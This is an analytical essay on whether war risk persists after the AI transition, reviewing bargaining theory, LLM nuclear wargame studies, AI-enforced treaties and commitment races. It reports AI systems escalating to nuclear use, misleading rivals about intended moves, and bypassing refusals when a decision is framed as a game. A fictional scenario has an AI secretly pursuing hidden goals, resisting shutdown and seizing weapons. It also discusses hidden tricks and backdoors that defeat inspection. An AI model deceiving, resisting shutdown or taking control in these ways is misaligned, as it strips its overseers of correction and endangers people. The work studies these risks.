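A much richer world might have less to fight over. Rendall and colleagues mentioned the possibility that scarcity would largely disappear as a source of conflict, and the bargaining model makes this idea precise. Suppose that half of the prize already gives a state 90% of the satisfaction it would get from the whole. A war at even odds gives it a 50% chance of complete satisfaction and a 50% chance of none, so its expected satisfaction is 50% before subtracting the costs of fighting. Such a state would accept far less than half of the prize to avoid war. It would also have less reason to fight a preventive war, since the smaller share it could expect later would still give it most of what it wanted.

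This works for comforts, because people eventually have enough of them. It works less well for survival, independence or supremacy, and a declining state may be fighting for any of these. It doesn't work at all for rulers or AI systems that value every additional unit of resources as much as the last, for instance because they want to create as many minds as possible.

Advanced AI may also make conquest more profitable. According to *AGI and War*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, most of the value of production currently comes from people, so killing them destroys most of what there is to gain. Once machines do most of the work, an invader could keep the output without the population's cooperation, or even if the population were gone. The post makes this point against the economist Garett Jones's suggestion that superintelligent AIs would rather trade with weaker parties than destroy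 them, as powerful people and countries mostly do now.

### Whether the shifts would stop

If new technology causes the shifts in power, they may end when there is little left to invent. In Powell's model, power shifts once and then stays constant, after which the two states have no reason to fight a preventive war. Secrets would also matter less. Powell quoted Fearon's finding that both sides in a civil war usually understand each other's abilities and resolve after a few years, and rivals whose technology had stopped changing would have much longer to learn.

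Fast progress would bring that time closer. If AI compresses a century of technological development into a decade, as MacAskill suggested, the largest shifts in power would come within a few decades, which would be far more dangerous than the centuries after them. This supports the claim that the transition is unique, because fast progress would both make it so dangerous and bring the danger to an end.

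But power can shift without new inventions. Alliances break up, governments fall, and one country may acquire more land, energy or computing power than another with the same technology. The last weapons to be invented might also favour whoever strikes first, and that advantage would then be permanent, even between evenly matched sides. A world with nothing left to invent would therefore be peaceful only if its technology happened to deter attack.

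### War between AI systems and humanity

Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026) applies the bargaining model to a rivalry between humanity and AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as we are. Goldstein thinks these systems might organise themselves through online polls, digital money and their own police forces, or might start a civil war inside a human state without ever forming a government.

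He argued that the usual causes of war would be unusually strong in this case. The two sides would struggle to agree on each side's odds of winning, because they would never have fought before and scores on AI tests don't translate into chances of victory. People who think of AIs as tools might also put their own chance of winning near 100%. Power would shift towards the AIs, perhaps in jumps, since AI systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may come to improve themselves. Many bargains would also change the balance of power. If people let AIs improve themselves, or AIs let people keep an off switch, the side that gave way would be weaker in every later negotiation.

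Goldstein also feared that such a war would be hard to limit. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that enemies stop at conspicuous lines, such as a coast or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons, because each expects the other to stop there too. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one wages total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if you think the other side is more likely than not to do the same. AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory of their own, in which case people would have nothing comparable to spare in return for the AIs' restraint.

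His remedies include better tests of military ability, limits on the growth of AI capabilities, property rights and trade, a vote for AIs in democratic institutions, and a physical territory for them, perhaps Antarctica. He also suggested that building AIs to many different designs would make it harder for them to unite. This points to a weakness in the scenario, which depends on two fairly united sides. If AIs had varied goals, some might side with people.

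Goldstein limited the model to AIs with about human-level power, because a vastly stronger side would bear almost no cost in a conflict. AIs that keep improving would soon leave that range, so such a war looks like a danger only during the transition. War among the AIs could remain a danger afterwards. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, raised Fearon's puzzle about such conflicts and argued that great ability might not be enough to prevent them. AGIs might fail to avoid a war that left all of them worse off, and they might not regard a war as costly even if it was terrible for us.

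### From war to hazard

Great-power wars can grow out of smaller ones, and Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, asked how AI might affect this. They broke the risk down into the rate of smaller wars, the share in which great powers take opposite sides, the share of those that escalate, and the share of escalations that nobody stops. Suppose, for illustration, that ten smaller wars start each year, great powers take opposite sides in a fifth of them, 5% of these escalate, and diplomats contain nine escalations in ten. The risk of a great-power war is then about 1% a year. If machines made decisions so fast that diplomats could contain only eight in ten, the risk would double.

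Kempkey and colleagues did not estimate the risk, but they expected AI to draw great powers further into smaller wars and make escalation harder to stop. In their view, the superpowers avoided direct war during the Cold War because they managed, sometimes only barely, a risk that was always high. Leaders then had hours to decide and could restrain or disown the forces they backed. In 2024 there were 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946.

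The historical record doesn't settle how often great powers fight. Powell cited a count of 78 wars between 1816 and 1985, but few set great powers against each other. World wars began in 1914 and 1939, a rate of nearly 2% a year from 1914 to the present. The peace since 1945 is weaker evidence of a lower rate than it might seem, because the chance of 81 years without a world war is about 20% at 2% a year and about 67% at 0.5% a year.

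Suppose, then, that the chance of a great-power war after the transition is 0.5% a year, and that one such war in ten is an existential catastrophe. Both figures are assumptions. The chance of at least one great-power war in a century is 39%, and the hazard is 0.5% × 1/10 = 0.05% a year, or about 5% a century. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Great-power war, chance per year | 1 in 10 is existential | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
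|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% a century | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

If the AI transition carries a 20% existential risk and the later risk is 5%, reducing risk by the same proportion is only four times as valuable during the transition as afterwards. If the later risk is 0.05%, it is 400 times as valuable. Later wars therefore undermine the transition's unique importance only if a substantial share of great-power wars would be existential.

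Most wars would not be existential catastrophes. To be one, a war would have to kill everyone, ruin civilisation beyond recovery, or give lasting control of the future to victors who waste it. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's people, and West Germany and Japan were rich again within a generation. Losers usually have reason to surrender before they lose everything, and winners have reason not to destroy what they are fighting to gain. After the transition, people and digital minds may also be harder to wipe out because they live in more places and keep copies of themselves elsewhere. However, engineered pathogens or later weapons could be far more destructive than anything armies have used so far, and automated forces could go on fighting after the people who started the war had died.

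The bargaining model gives another reason to expect a small share. Rational rivals have the least reason to start the most destructive wars, which are also the most likely to end civilisation. An existential war would more probably come from a false alarm, rivals who both underestimated the damage, a leader who expected to escape it, or AIs that did not count human deaths as a loss.

Such causes do not depend on shifts in power, so they could persist after invention ends. Rendall and colleagues called it a statistical near-certainty that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run. If the chance of a great-power war is 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one within five centuries is about 92%. The chance of an existential war in that time is about 22% if one great-power war in ten is existential, and 0.25% if one in a thousand is.

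## How AI models behave in simulated crises and negotiations

The bargaining model describes what rational rivals would do, but AI systems might act differently. Researchers have begun to test this by having language models play the leaders of rival states. One of the most detailed of these experiments, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash through 21 simulated nuclear crises.

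### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of defence studies at King's College London, had each pair of models play six simulated crises against each other, and each model play one against a copy of itself. Each model played one of two states resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced its intended action and then chose its actual one, with both sides moving at the same time.

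The models chose from a scale of 30 actions, running from complete surrender through diplomatic protests, conventional attacks and nuclear threats to the destruction of the rival's capital and cities. They received a verbal description of each action but not its position on the scale. The side that acted more aggressively generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough won outright.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, and 76% of the games reached threats to destroy cities. Full-scale nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, because Payne had given every nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of escalating by up to three steps. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Because Payne set the accident rate,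 the game doesn't show how often real accidents would happen, but it illustrates how a leader who never intends a full-scale war can end up in one by acting close to the top of the escalation ladder.

Nuclear threats seldom made the other side retreat. Rivals became less aggressive after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, most of which were signals or threats. After actual strikes, the figure was 14% by one of Payne's two counts and 18% by the other.

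Deadlines made a large difference. In the nine games without one, GPT-5.2 mostly held back, and it lost all four of its games against other models. In the twelve games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time it played, and it won six of its eight games. Claude won six out of six games without a deadline and two out of six with one. The games with deadlines also had different stories and stakes, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

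### The same model in other games

The worry about escalation goes back to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), in which five older models ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. All five tended to escalate, often suddenly and occasionally as far as nuclear use. Later studies confirmed that models can escalate this way, but found that how often they do so depends heavily on how researchers set up the game.

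In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models on what a real country should do. In the scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. They recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but no model recommended using them more than 1.9% of the time. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts.

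Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision at the end of a board game, which was whether to launch nuclear weapons. Only their side had these weapons, launching them would win the game, and the rival could not retaliate. GPT-5.2 launched at least 93% of the time even when its side would have won anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 40% of runs in English and never in Japanese. Claude's rate rose to 93% when Touchent added an instruction to do all its thinking in English, and was 37% when the instruction was to think in Japanese instead.

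GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments:

| Set-up | How often GPT-5.2 used or recommended using nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues: advice to a real country | At most 1.9% of answers |
| Payne: crisis without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne: crisis with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent: one move, with no possible retaliation | 93% to 100% of runs |

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons more often in games whose designers put more emphasis on winning. The games differ in other ways too, but League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, came to a similar suspicion after running their own wargame, described in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). In it, two nuclear states with a border dispute at first set their own goals, and they found ways to avoid war even after one of them received new tactical weapons. When League and Dawson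 told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear strikes. They had only three versions of the game and ran each a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so the goals may not fully explain why their results differ from Payne's.

Others blame the models' training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, pointed out that published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less about how to accept defeat, and that governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons.

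Payne anticipated the complaint that Cold War details would prime the models. He replied that each model played both sides and kept its own style on each, and that imitating the Cold War should have produced careful crisis management, not rapid escalation. This is a fair answer to the charge that the models were only re-enacting history, but it does not address how the goals given to the models may have affected their choices. Some scenarios came close to recommending a nuclear strike. In the one where Gemini chose full-scale war, Payne had told both sides that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action".

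Instructions can also make models more cautious. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model that had little safety training. They added fewer than 50 words asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting. This cut the average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions, although tension still rose over the game's 14 days.

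### From games to a post-transition world

Panda and Reddie argued that wargames between models produce data about models and little evidence of how people would fight. That is a good objection to using them to predict human wars, but after the AI transition the models' behaviour may be what matters. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists and will do so more (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

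It is unclear whether a model would act in a real war as it does in a game. Several of the models Touchent tested, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but answered once Touchent described the decision as a move in an academic game. Models may therefore be more restrained when they think the stakes are real. That restraint would not help much if somebody could present a real decision to them as a game.

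Models may also repeat patterns from their training data instead of responding to the current situation. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. There are no histories of wars between AI powers, so it is hard to guess what a model would imitate in one.

Few studies compare AI models with people in simulated crises. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with groups of university students who had received the same briefings and options in four crisis exercises. The models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Both the students and the models tended to choose harsher actions as the crisis went on, so escalation in such exercises is not unique to AI models. However, the students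 were not experienced leaders, and no human has ever reached the top of the escalation ladder in a real crisis.

Newer models have already replaced the ones in these studies, and the systems that would run states after the transition would be far more capable. They might find bargains that GPT-5.2 missed. The experiments can't show whether they would, and can at most reveal ways a system might fail. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, made the same point about military use today, arguing that wargames can expose failures but cannot show that a system is safe.

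Making AI models more capable would not change who sets their goals. If models escalate mainly because they are instructed to win, what happens after the transition depends on what rival powers tell their systems to do, and each power has some reason to tell them to win. In Payne's games without deadlines, the most restrained model lost to every rival. The scoring favoured aggression, so this doesn't prove that restraint loses wars, but a government that believed restraint loses wars would be reluctant to build a restrained system.

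### Misjudging the rival

Payne gave each side an estimate of the other's forces, so the main uncertainty was what the rival would be willing to do. On a scale that went up to 1,000, the models' forecasts came within 50 points of the rival's actual move 51% to 66% of the time. In 6% to 11% of forecasts, they underestimated the move by at least 200 points, the difference between a nuclear test and a nuclear strike.

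Some of these mistakes decided games. On the eleventh turn of a twelve-turn crisis, Claude was close to outright victory and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. Gemini twice expected GPT-5.2 to hold back on a turn that ended in full-scale war, once after noting that GPT-5.2's false alarms might be hiding a real attack.

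Models also seem to misjudge real wars. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested them on the early stages of that year's conflict in the Middle East, giving them only the information available at each point. They were more reliable about economics and logistics than about politics with many actors, and at first they expected the fighting to end quickly.

Better models should make better forecasts, but their rivals would also be better at hiding their plans and would still have the reasons Fearon described for hiding them. Payne's games don't show whether models overrate their own chances of winning a war, because the models had to forecast only the next move.

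### Keeping promises

The models were free to act differently from what they had announced. GPT-5.2 and Claude matched their announcements, or came close, about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. Claude matched its announcements in 84% of its minor moves, but once it reached the level of nuclear threats, it went further than it had announced in well over half of its moves. Its rivals did not adjust, even though they could see its record.

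This shows that models will mislead a rival when it benefits them, but it isn't quite a commitment problem. Each side saw the other's announcement only after both had moved, so neither could offer restraint in exchange for the other's, and the rules had no way to make a promise binding. The games about rising and declining powers came closer to Powell's model. In all of them, Payne found models arguing that they should act before the balance shifted. However, the scenario had suggested this, and Claude cited a warning in it that the opportunity might not come again.

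Copies of the same model did not always trust each other. Two copies of Claude escalated to nuclear-level actions by the fourth turn, and their game ended by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while one of them slowly lost ground. Each model played itself only once, and these two pairs had different scenarios, so the contrast may not be entirely due to the models. The copies also could not read each other's reasoning or code, so the games do not show whether AI systems that could inspect one another would cooperate more.

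Trust is easier to study in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Playing many rounds gives them a reason to cooperate, because a player who defects can expect punishment later. Payne described an earlier study with Baptiste Alloui-Cros of nearly 32,000 such decisions by language models. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, which was disastrous for them among hostile players. Google's Gemini exploited cooperators and punished defectors, and Anthropic's Claude adapted to its opponents.

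A few long-lived powers would also meet repeatedly, which gives them a reason to protect their reputations. That reason disappears when one of them expects a last round. This may partly explain why GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained while there was always another turn, but attacked when there was a last one. In a post-transition world, the equivalent of the last turn would be a moment when one power thought it could permanently disarm its rivals.

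### Refusing to compromise

Eight of the 30 actions in Payne's game were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in 21 games. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their original positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne called the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming. He suggested that training might teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that they might think any concession would ruin their reputation.

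The game's design offers a simpler explanation. A player that backed down while its rival advanced lost territory, and the models could see this in each turn's results. Several scenarios also included warnings that giving way would drive away the models' allies or invite new challenges. Most importantly, the players could stop fighting, but the list of actions did not include a deal to divide the disputed territory, which is what Fearon's rational states would look for.

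Models seem more likely to back down in games with other rules. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence institute RUSI, describes simulations in which decisive victories were rare and most conflicts ended in stalemate, a pause or coercive bargaining after severe damage. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than the other models tested.

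Some models will accept defeat. In one version of Touchent's game, the model's side was certain to lose unless it launched. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of English runs but only 43% of Japanese runs. In one Japanese run, it wrote that a nation that chose genocide to win did not deserve victory.

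## How a treaty enforced by AI systems could end war, and how it could fail

In Powell's account, a rising state cannot commit to keeping promises it makes while weak, and a treaty doesn't help if nobody can punish violations. This problem could disappear if one actor became too strong for anyone to challenge, or if rivals handed enforcement to AI systems they all trusted. Either way, hard power, the ability to coerce by force, would end up in one place, and the post-transition hazard from war could fall close to zero.

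### One actor wins

No state has ever ruled the whole world, but Assadi noted in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that a burst of growth in one country could change that. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to about 15%. A similar acceleration today could take the United States or China from roughly 15% to 95%. But several countries might accelerate at about the same time, which would leave the balance of power much as it was. Influence also depends on weapons. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of the influence. A reliable missile shield would weaken such deterrents and could let one country conquer the rest without being much richer.

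Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a scenario in which a world government emerges without anyone setting out to create one. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whose instructions it will follow, and the obvious choice is the project's board. If the AGI then improves itself quickly, the board could soon command technology far beyond anyone else's. The board might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army in a short time, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop them from building superintelligence.

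Whether this happens depends on how fast progress is, how long it lasts and how much the project relies on outsiders. A private company would probably not get that far, because its government could take it over. Rival countries could threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, until the leading country gave them a copy of the model. These tactics would work less well against a coalition that controlled the whole chip supply.

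Forethought tentatively concludes from this that several democratic governments should run the project together, under temporary rules that they must renegotiate after a set number of years. It also suggests fixing their voting shares, since otherwise a country could gain power by mass-producing digital citizens. Countries outside the project should get a large share of the benefits and credible assurances that it will respect their sovereignty, because otherwise they might steal the model or bomb the data centres. These promises are hard to make credible, since a coalition that is about to dominate everyone has the same problem as any other rising power: it can't easily commit to keeping its promises once it is stronger.

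Dominance also ends war only while it lasts. Assadi observed that a world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth will remain habitable. Rivalry can last longer than people expect. In the early 1950s the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseen happened, the century would end in a world government or in catastrophe. Instead, nuclear-armed rivals faced each other for decades.

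### Why an enforcer would make promises credible

Within a country, people can rely on contracts because the state punishes those who break them. States have occasionally set up an authority above themselves to enforce their agreements. The American states gave control of force to a federal government, and the members of the European Union gave up some sovereignty in return for rules that bind the other members too. The great powers have never done this, because no global institution has existed that all of them would trust with enough force to restrain them.

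An AI might be easier to trust to enforce a treaty than an institution run by people. Its designers could give it a fixed set of rules and control of weapons, and it would not age, retire or need a successor. Bostrom and Shulman have called such systems "treaty bots", and MacAskill has discussed using AI to make treaties between countries binding.

In the earlier example of a rising power, a war would cut the 100 a year that the two states share to 80. Both would rather give the declining state 45 and the rising one 55 than fight, but the deal fails because the rising state could later get 64 by fighting. Now suppose that an enforcer will fight beside whichever state keeps its word. If this cuts the rising state's chance of winning from 80% to below about 69%, it would expect less than 55 from a war, so it will keep the deal. The enforcer doesn't have to be stronger than everyone else, although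 a stronger one would let both states scrap most of their weapons.

An enforcer that both sides trusted could also help when they disagree about who would win a war. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) imagines two countries that both trust a war simulator. The simulator's results could set the odds of a lottery for the disputed territory, and the enforcer could make the loser hand it over. Even rivals with directly opposed goals should prefer this lottery to a fight with the same odds, because it avoids the destruction. The exception is an agent that values its rival's suffering as an end in itself, because the destruction is part of what it wants.

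Some agreements work without an armed enforcer. Assadi described how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, in the 1970s divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for them, moved one spot along each day and policed one another. States would have a stronger incentive to cheat on disarmament than these fishers had to cheat for a day's catch, because a state that cheated might gain control of the world.

### How rivals could check the enforcer

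Each side would need to know that the AI enforcing the treaty wasn't secretly working for the other. Each side's experts or AI systems could inspect the enforcer's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The rivals could also train a new model together, with each side watching the data and code, so that neither had to accept a system the other had already built. They could then keep it in joint custody to prevent either side from running or altering it alone.

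These checks need not be perfect. Suppose the declining state thinks the enforcer might betray it and leave it with nothing. A deal worth 45 is better than a war worth 40 if the chance of betrayal is below about 11%. The rising state, which gets 55, could accept a risk of up to 27%. If war would destroy half of everything, both states could accept an equal split at any risk below 50%. The more destructive weapons are, the less the states need to trust the enforcer, unless betrayal would be much worse than losing a war.

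Few leaders today would give a shared AI control of their weapons. They might be more willing once AI ran most of their armed forces and their economy, because systems they already relied on would be negotiating the deal and explaining why it was better than war. Agreements could also start small, perhaps with shared monitoring of large data centres, and expand if the early ones worked.

Optimists expect this growth to be fast and to end in a permanent settlement, because anyone who accepts the division of power would rather not spend money defending it or risk losing it later. This argument is convincing for a state that expects to decline, but a state that expects to grow would rather wait unless it feared that its rivals would attack first.

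### A story in which the deal holds

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario, set mostly in 2027, of how such a treaty might arise. An American company's best model, Agent-4, secretly has goals that conflict with those of its makers. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy, which forms an alliance with China's leading model, later named Deep-2. When the American government orders Agent-4's shutdown, the AI publishes its weights and offers its help to dozens of governments, many of which fear American domination. It gains control of weapons in several of their countries. The United States relies on Elara-3, a rival company's model that shares its makers' goals.

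In December, Iranian drones hit an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn of a nuclear response if American AI keeps advancing. Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate only a 10% chance of taking over the world, and they know that America's greater computing power will soon leave them behind. So they offer Elara-3 a deal to leave Earth alone in return for most of space. Deep-2 gets 50%, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies. Agent-4 and Deep-2 get more than their strength justifies because Elara-3 dislikes destruction and would rather take a small share than risk everything.

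The three AIs then design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce a public treaty on AI and, secretly, their division of space. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, which must be new chips that can run nothing else. Manufacturing them takes nearly a year. Until then, governments rely on crude measures that inspectors can check directly. They shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, cut the fast connections between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a new model, and search for hidden data centres. Consensus-1 is in place by the end of 2028, and the deal holds from then on.

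The scenario's happy ending is largely an assumption. Its author could equally imagine the treaty breaking down and a world war following, and chose the version in which it holds largely because it was easier to model. The plot also needs one leading AI to be trustworthy, inspectors to be able to recognise copies of Agent-4 even when it tries to fool them, and governments to have already developed ways to check chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped with the scenario, found the events a bit too fast and too optimistic. He thought that the United States might have kept racing and won, or that a third world war might have started, although he added that events like the scenario's happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises.

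### Hidden tricks and unknown goals

Reading a program's code does not always reveal what it will do. The Underhanded C Contest challenges programmers to write code that looks innocent but misbehaves, and in 2015 its theme was nuclear inspection. Entrants had to write a program that would check whether a warhead was real, and hide in it a way of passing a fake. As The Register (2016) explained, the winning program stored each measurement as an eight-byte number in one file and read it as two four-byte numbers in another, so it examined only the first half of the data and misread that half. A country could have passed off a warhead containing very little fissile material as a real one by adding a harmless compound that produced the right signal.

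Scott Craver, the professor who runs the Underhanded C contest, described the winning code, which hid a trick, as "completely innocent, simple, short and readable" in Nuclear Threat Initiative's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*. A large AI model consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, so a trick hidden in one would be far harder to find. Each side's own AI systems would help look for tricks, but those systems would need checking too, and rivals could use equally good ones to hide the tricks.

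Even a thorough inspection of the weights may not show how a model will act in an untested situation. Goldstein listed the difficulty of interpreting AI systems as one reason AIs and people might misjudge each other, and two states examining an enforcer would have the same difficulty. Even if they trained it together, one of them might have secretly added something to the training data. Training might also give the enforcer goals that neither state intended. That would be worse than an ordinary broken treaty, because both states would have disarmed and left the enforcer armed. Rivals could reduce this danger by giving the enforcer fewer weapons or by splitting its powers among several AIs with different designs, but a weaker enforcer would also be less able to stop a state that broke the treaty.

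### Striking before the deal, and who gains from it

The same rapid progress that makes a treaty attractive could start a war before anyone has built the enforcer. A state that expects a rival to disarm it within months has to choose between attacking now and trusting a treaty that may take a year to set up. An attack might fail, and higher stakes also increase the pressure to negotiate, so it is reasonable to hope that the state would negotiate instead. But that requires both sides to stop the race while they talk. The crude measures in the AI Futures story could achieve that, since they are visible and work at once. However, a partial shutdown that left one side ahead would shift power again and could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

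If the treaty succeeds, it locks in the distribution of power that existed when the parties signed it. A treaty between two dictators could keep both in power for good, and leaders whose AI systems answered to them personally could divide the world between themselves at everyone else's expense. In the scenario, humanity permanently loses three-quarters of space, and the Chinese government, which has trusted Deep-2, falls. The parties could limit the treaty to weapons and leave everything else open, or make it temporary, as Forethought suggested for the first AGI project. But as a temporary treaty neared its end, the parties would again fear a shift in power.

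A lasting settlement would make the AI transition a turning point even if its terms were bad. A peace that gave most of the future to AI systems with worthless goals could be an existential catastrophe.

### Commitment races

A treaty bot makes promises believable, and the same technology could make threats believable. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that this could set off a race among agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions, regardless of how a situation came about. He called such agents bullies because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards because they will give in to a credible threat unless they have a reputation to protect. Each therefore gains by binding itself to a demand before the other does.

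The game of Chicken shows both the advantage and the danger. Two drivers race towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves they crash. Here are the payoffs for two powers in the same position, A's first:

| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A stands firm | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

Suppose neither A nor B can bind itself. If each stands firm one time in six, neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour. They then clash about 3% of the time, and each gets 2.7 on average. If only A can bind itself, and B can see the commitment, A commits to standing firm and B yields. They don't clash, and A gets 5 while B gets 1.

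Now suppose that both sides can commit, but each must decide whether to do so before seeing what the other has done. If only one commits, the other sees this in time and yields, and if neither commits, they play the original game. In the equilibrium of this larger game, each side commits 19% of the time, the chance of a clash nearly doubles, and both are worse off than if neither could commit.

Commitments can also prevent the clash if they are conditional. Each power could bind itself to yield if the other has adopted the same rule, and to stand firm otherwise. If each can check the other's rule, both yield and get 3. A power that abandoned the rule would get at most 1, because the other would then stand firm.

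| Power to commit | Chance of a clash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 2.8% | 2.7 each |
| A only, visibly | 0% | 5 for A, 1 for B |
| Both, without seeing the other's choice | 5.4% | 2.4 each |
| Both, conditionally and with checks | 0% | 3 each |

The 5.4% figure depends on each side correctly estimating how likely the other is to commit. If each is sure that the other will yield, both commit and the clash is certain. Hurrying also makes a clash more likely. If two AIs each commit at a random moment within the same hour, and each takes a minute to notice the other's commitment, there is about a 3% chance that both will commit before noticing. If they each commit at a random moment in the first five minutes instead, the chance is 36%.

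*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives a similar example in which two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either can see what the other has done. Each could instead promise to back down if the demands were incompatible. But a rival that knew about the promise could demand more, so both might prefer a commitment they couldn't withdraw.

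Two AIs that only wanted fair treatment could end up in the same position. Suppose that A values every extra piece of a territory equally, while B is fully satisfied with half of it. The Nash solution, a standard rule for fair bargaining, maximises the product of the two sides' gains and gives each of them half. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, another standard rule, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. A then gets two-thirds of the territory and B gets one-third, which leaves each with two-thirds of full satisfaction. If A is committed to fighting anyone who offers it less than its Kalai-Smorodinsky share, and B to fighting anyone who offers it less than its Nash share, together they demand about 117% of the territory. In a similar example of Kokotajlo's, the two AIs meet only years after making their commitments, and are then locked into total war. A mistake made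 during the AI transition could therefore increase the risk of war long afterwards.

People rarely make such threats today, and an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous might see the trap. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could make a threat irrevocable by altering its own code, that some AIs would be hard to retaliate against, and that the incentive to hurry would push them to commit before thinking things through. He was not certain the problem was big. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) was more optimistic, arguing that an AI could resist the pressure by not predicting its rival's behaviour until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and claimed only that the proposed solution might prevent disaster when demands overlap slightly.

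### Showing strength without showing weakness

Making AI systems more open to inspection might slow a commitment race or speed it up. Clifton pointed out that a country that watches its rival closely can catch it building a doomsday device, but also that a driver in a game of chicken has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it. Laws could forbid the worst commitments, as they already stop people from arranging for the police to jail them if they fail to carry out a threat. But powers with no government above them would need someone to enforce such laws.

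He also suggested more careful commitments, in which a power threatens to fight only if its rival refuses a particular split. In the game above, each power expects about 2.7 without commitments, so both would gain from a split that gives each of them 3. But a single take-it-or-leave-it offer fails if the two have different ideas of fairness, so they would do better to commit to a bargaining procedure.

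Inspections can endanger the country being inspected. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country with a strong army that a rival believes may be weak. The country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Suppose a sneak attack on the right place would gain the rival 10 and an attack on the wrong one would lose it 15. Without inspections, the rival would lose 2.5 on average by attacking, so it won't try. After an inspection, it would gain 10 for certain. The strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and its rival, still believing it may be weak, offers too little to avoid a war.

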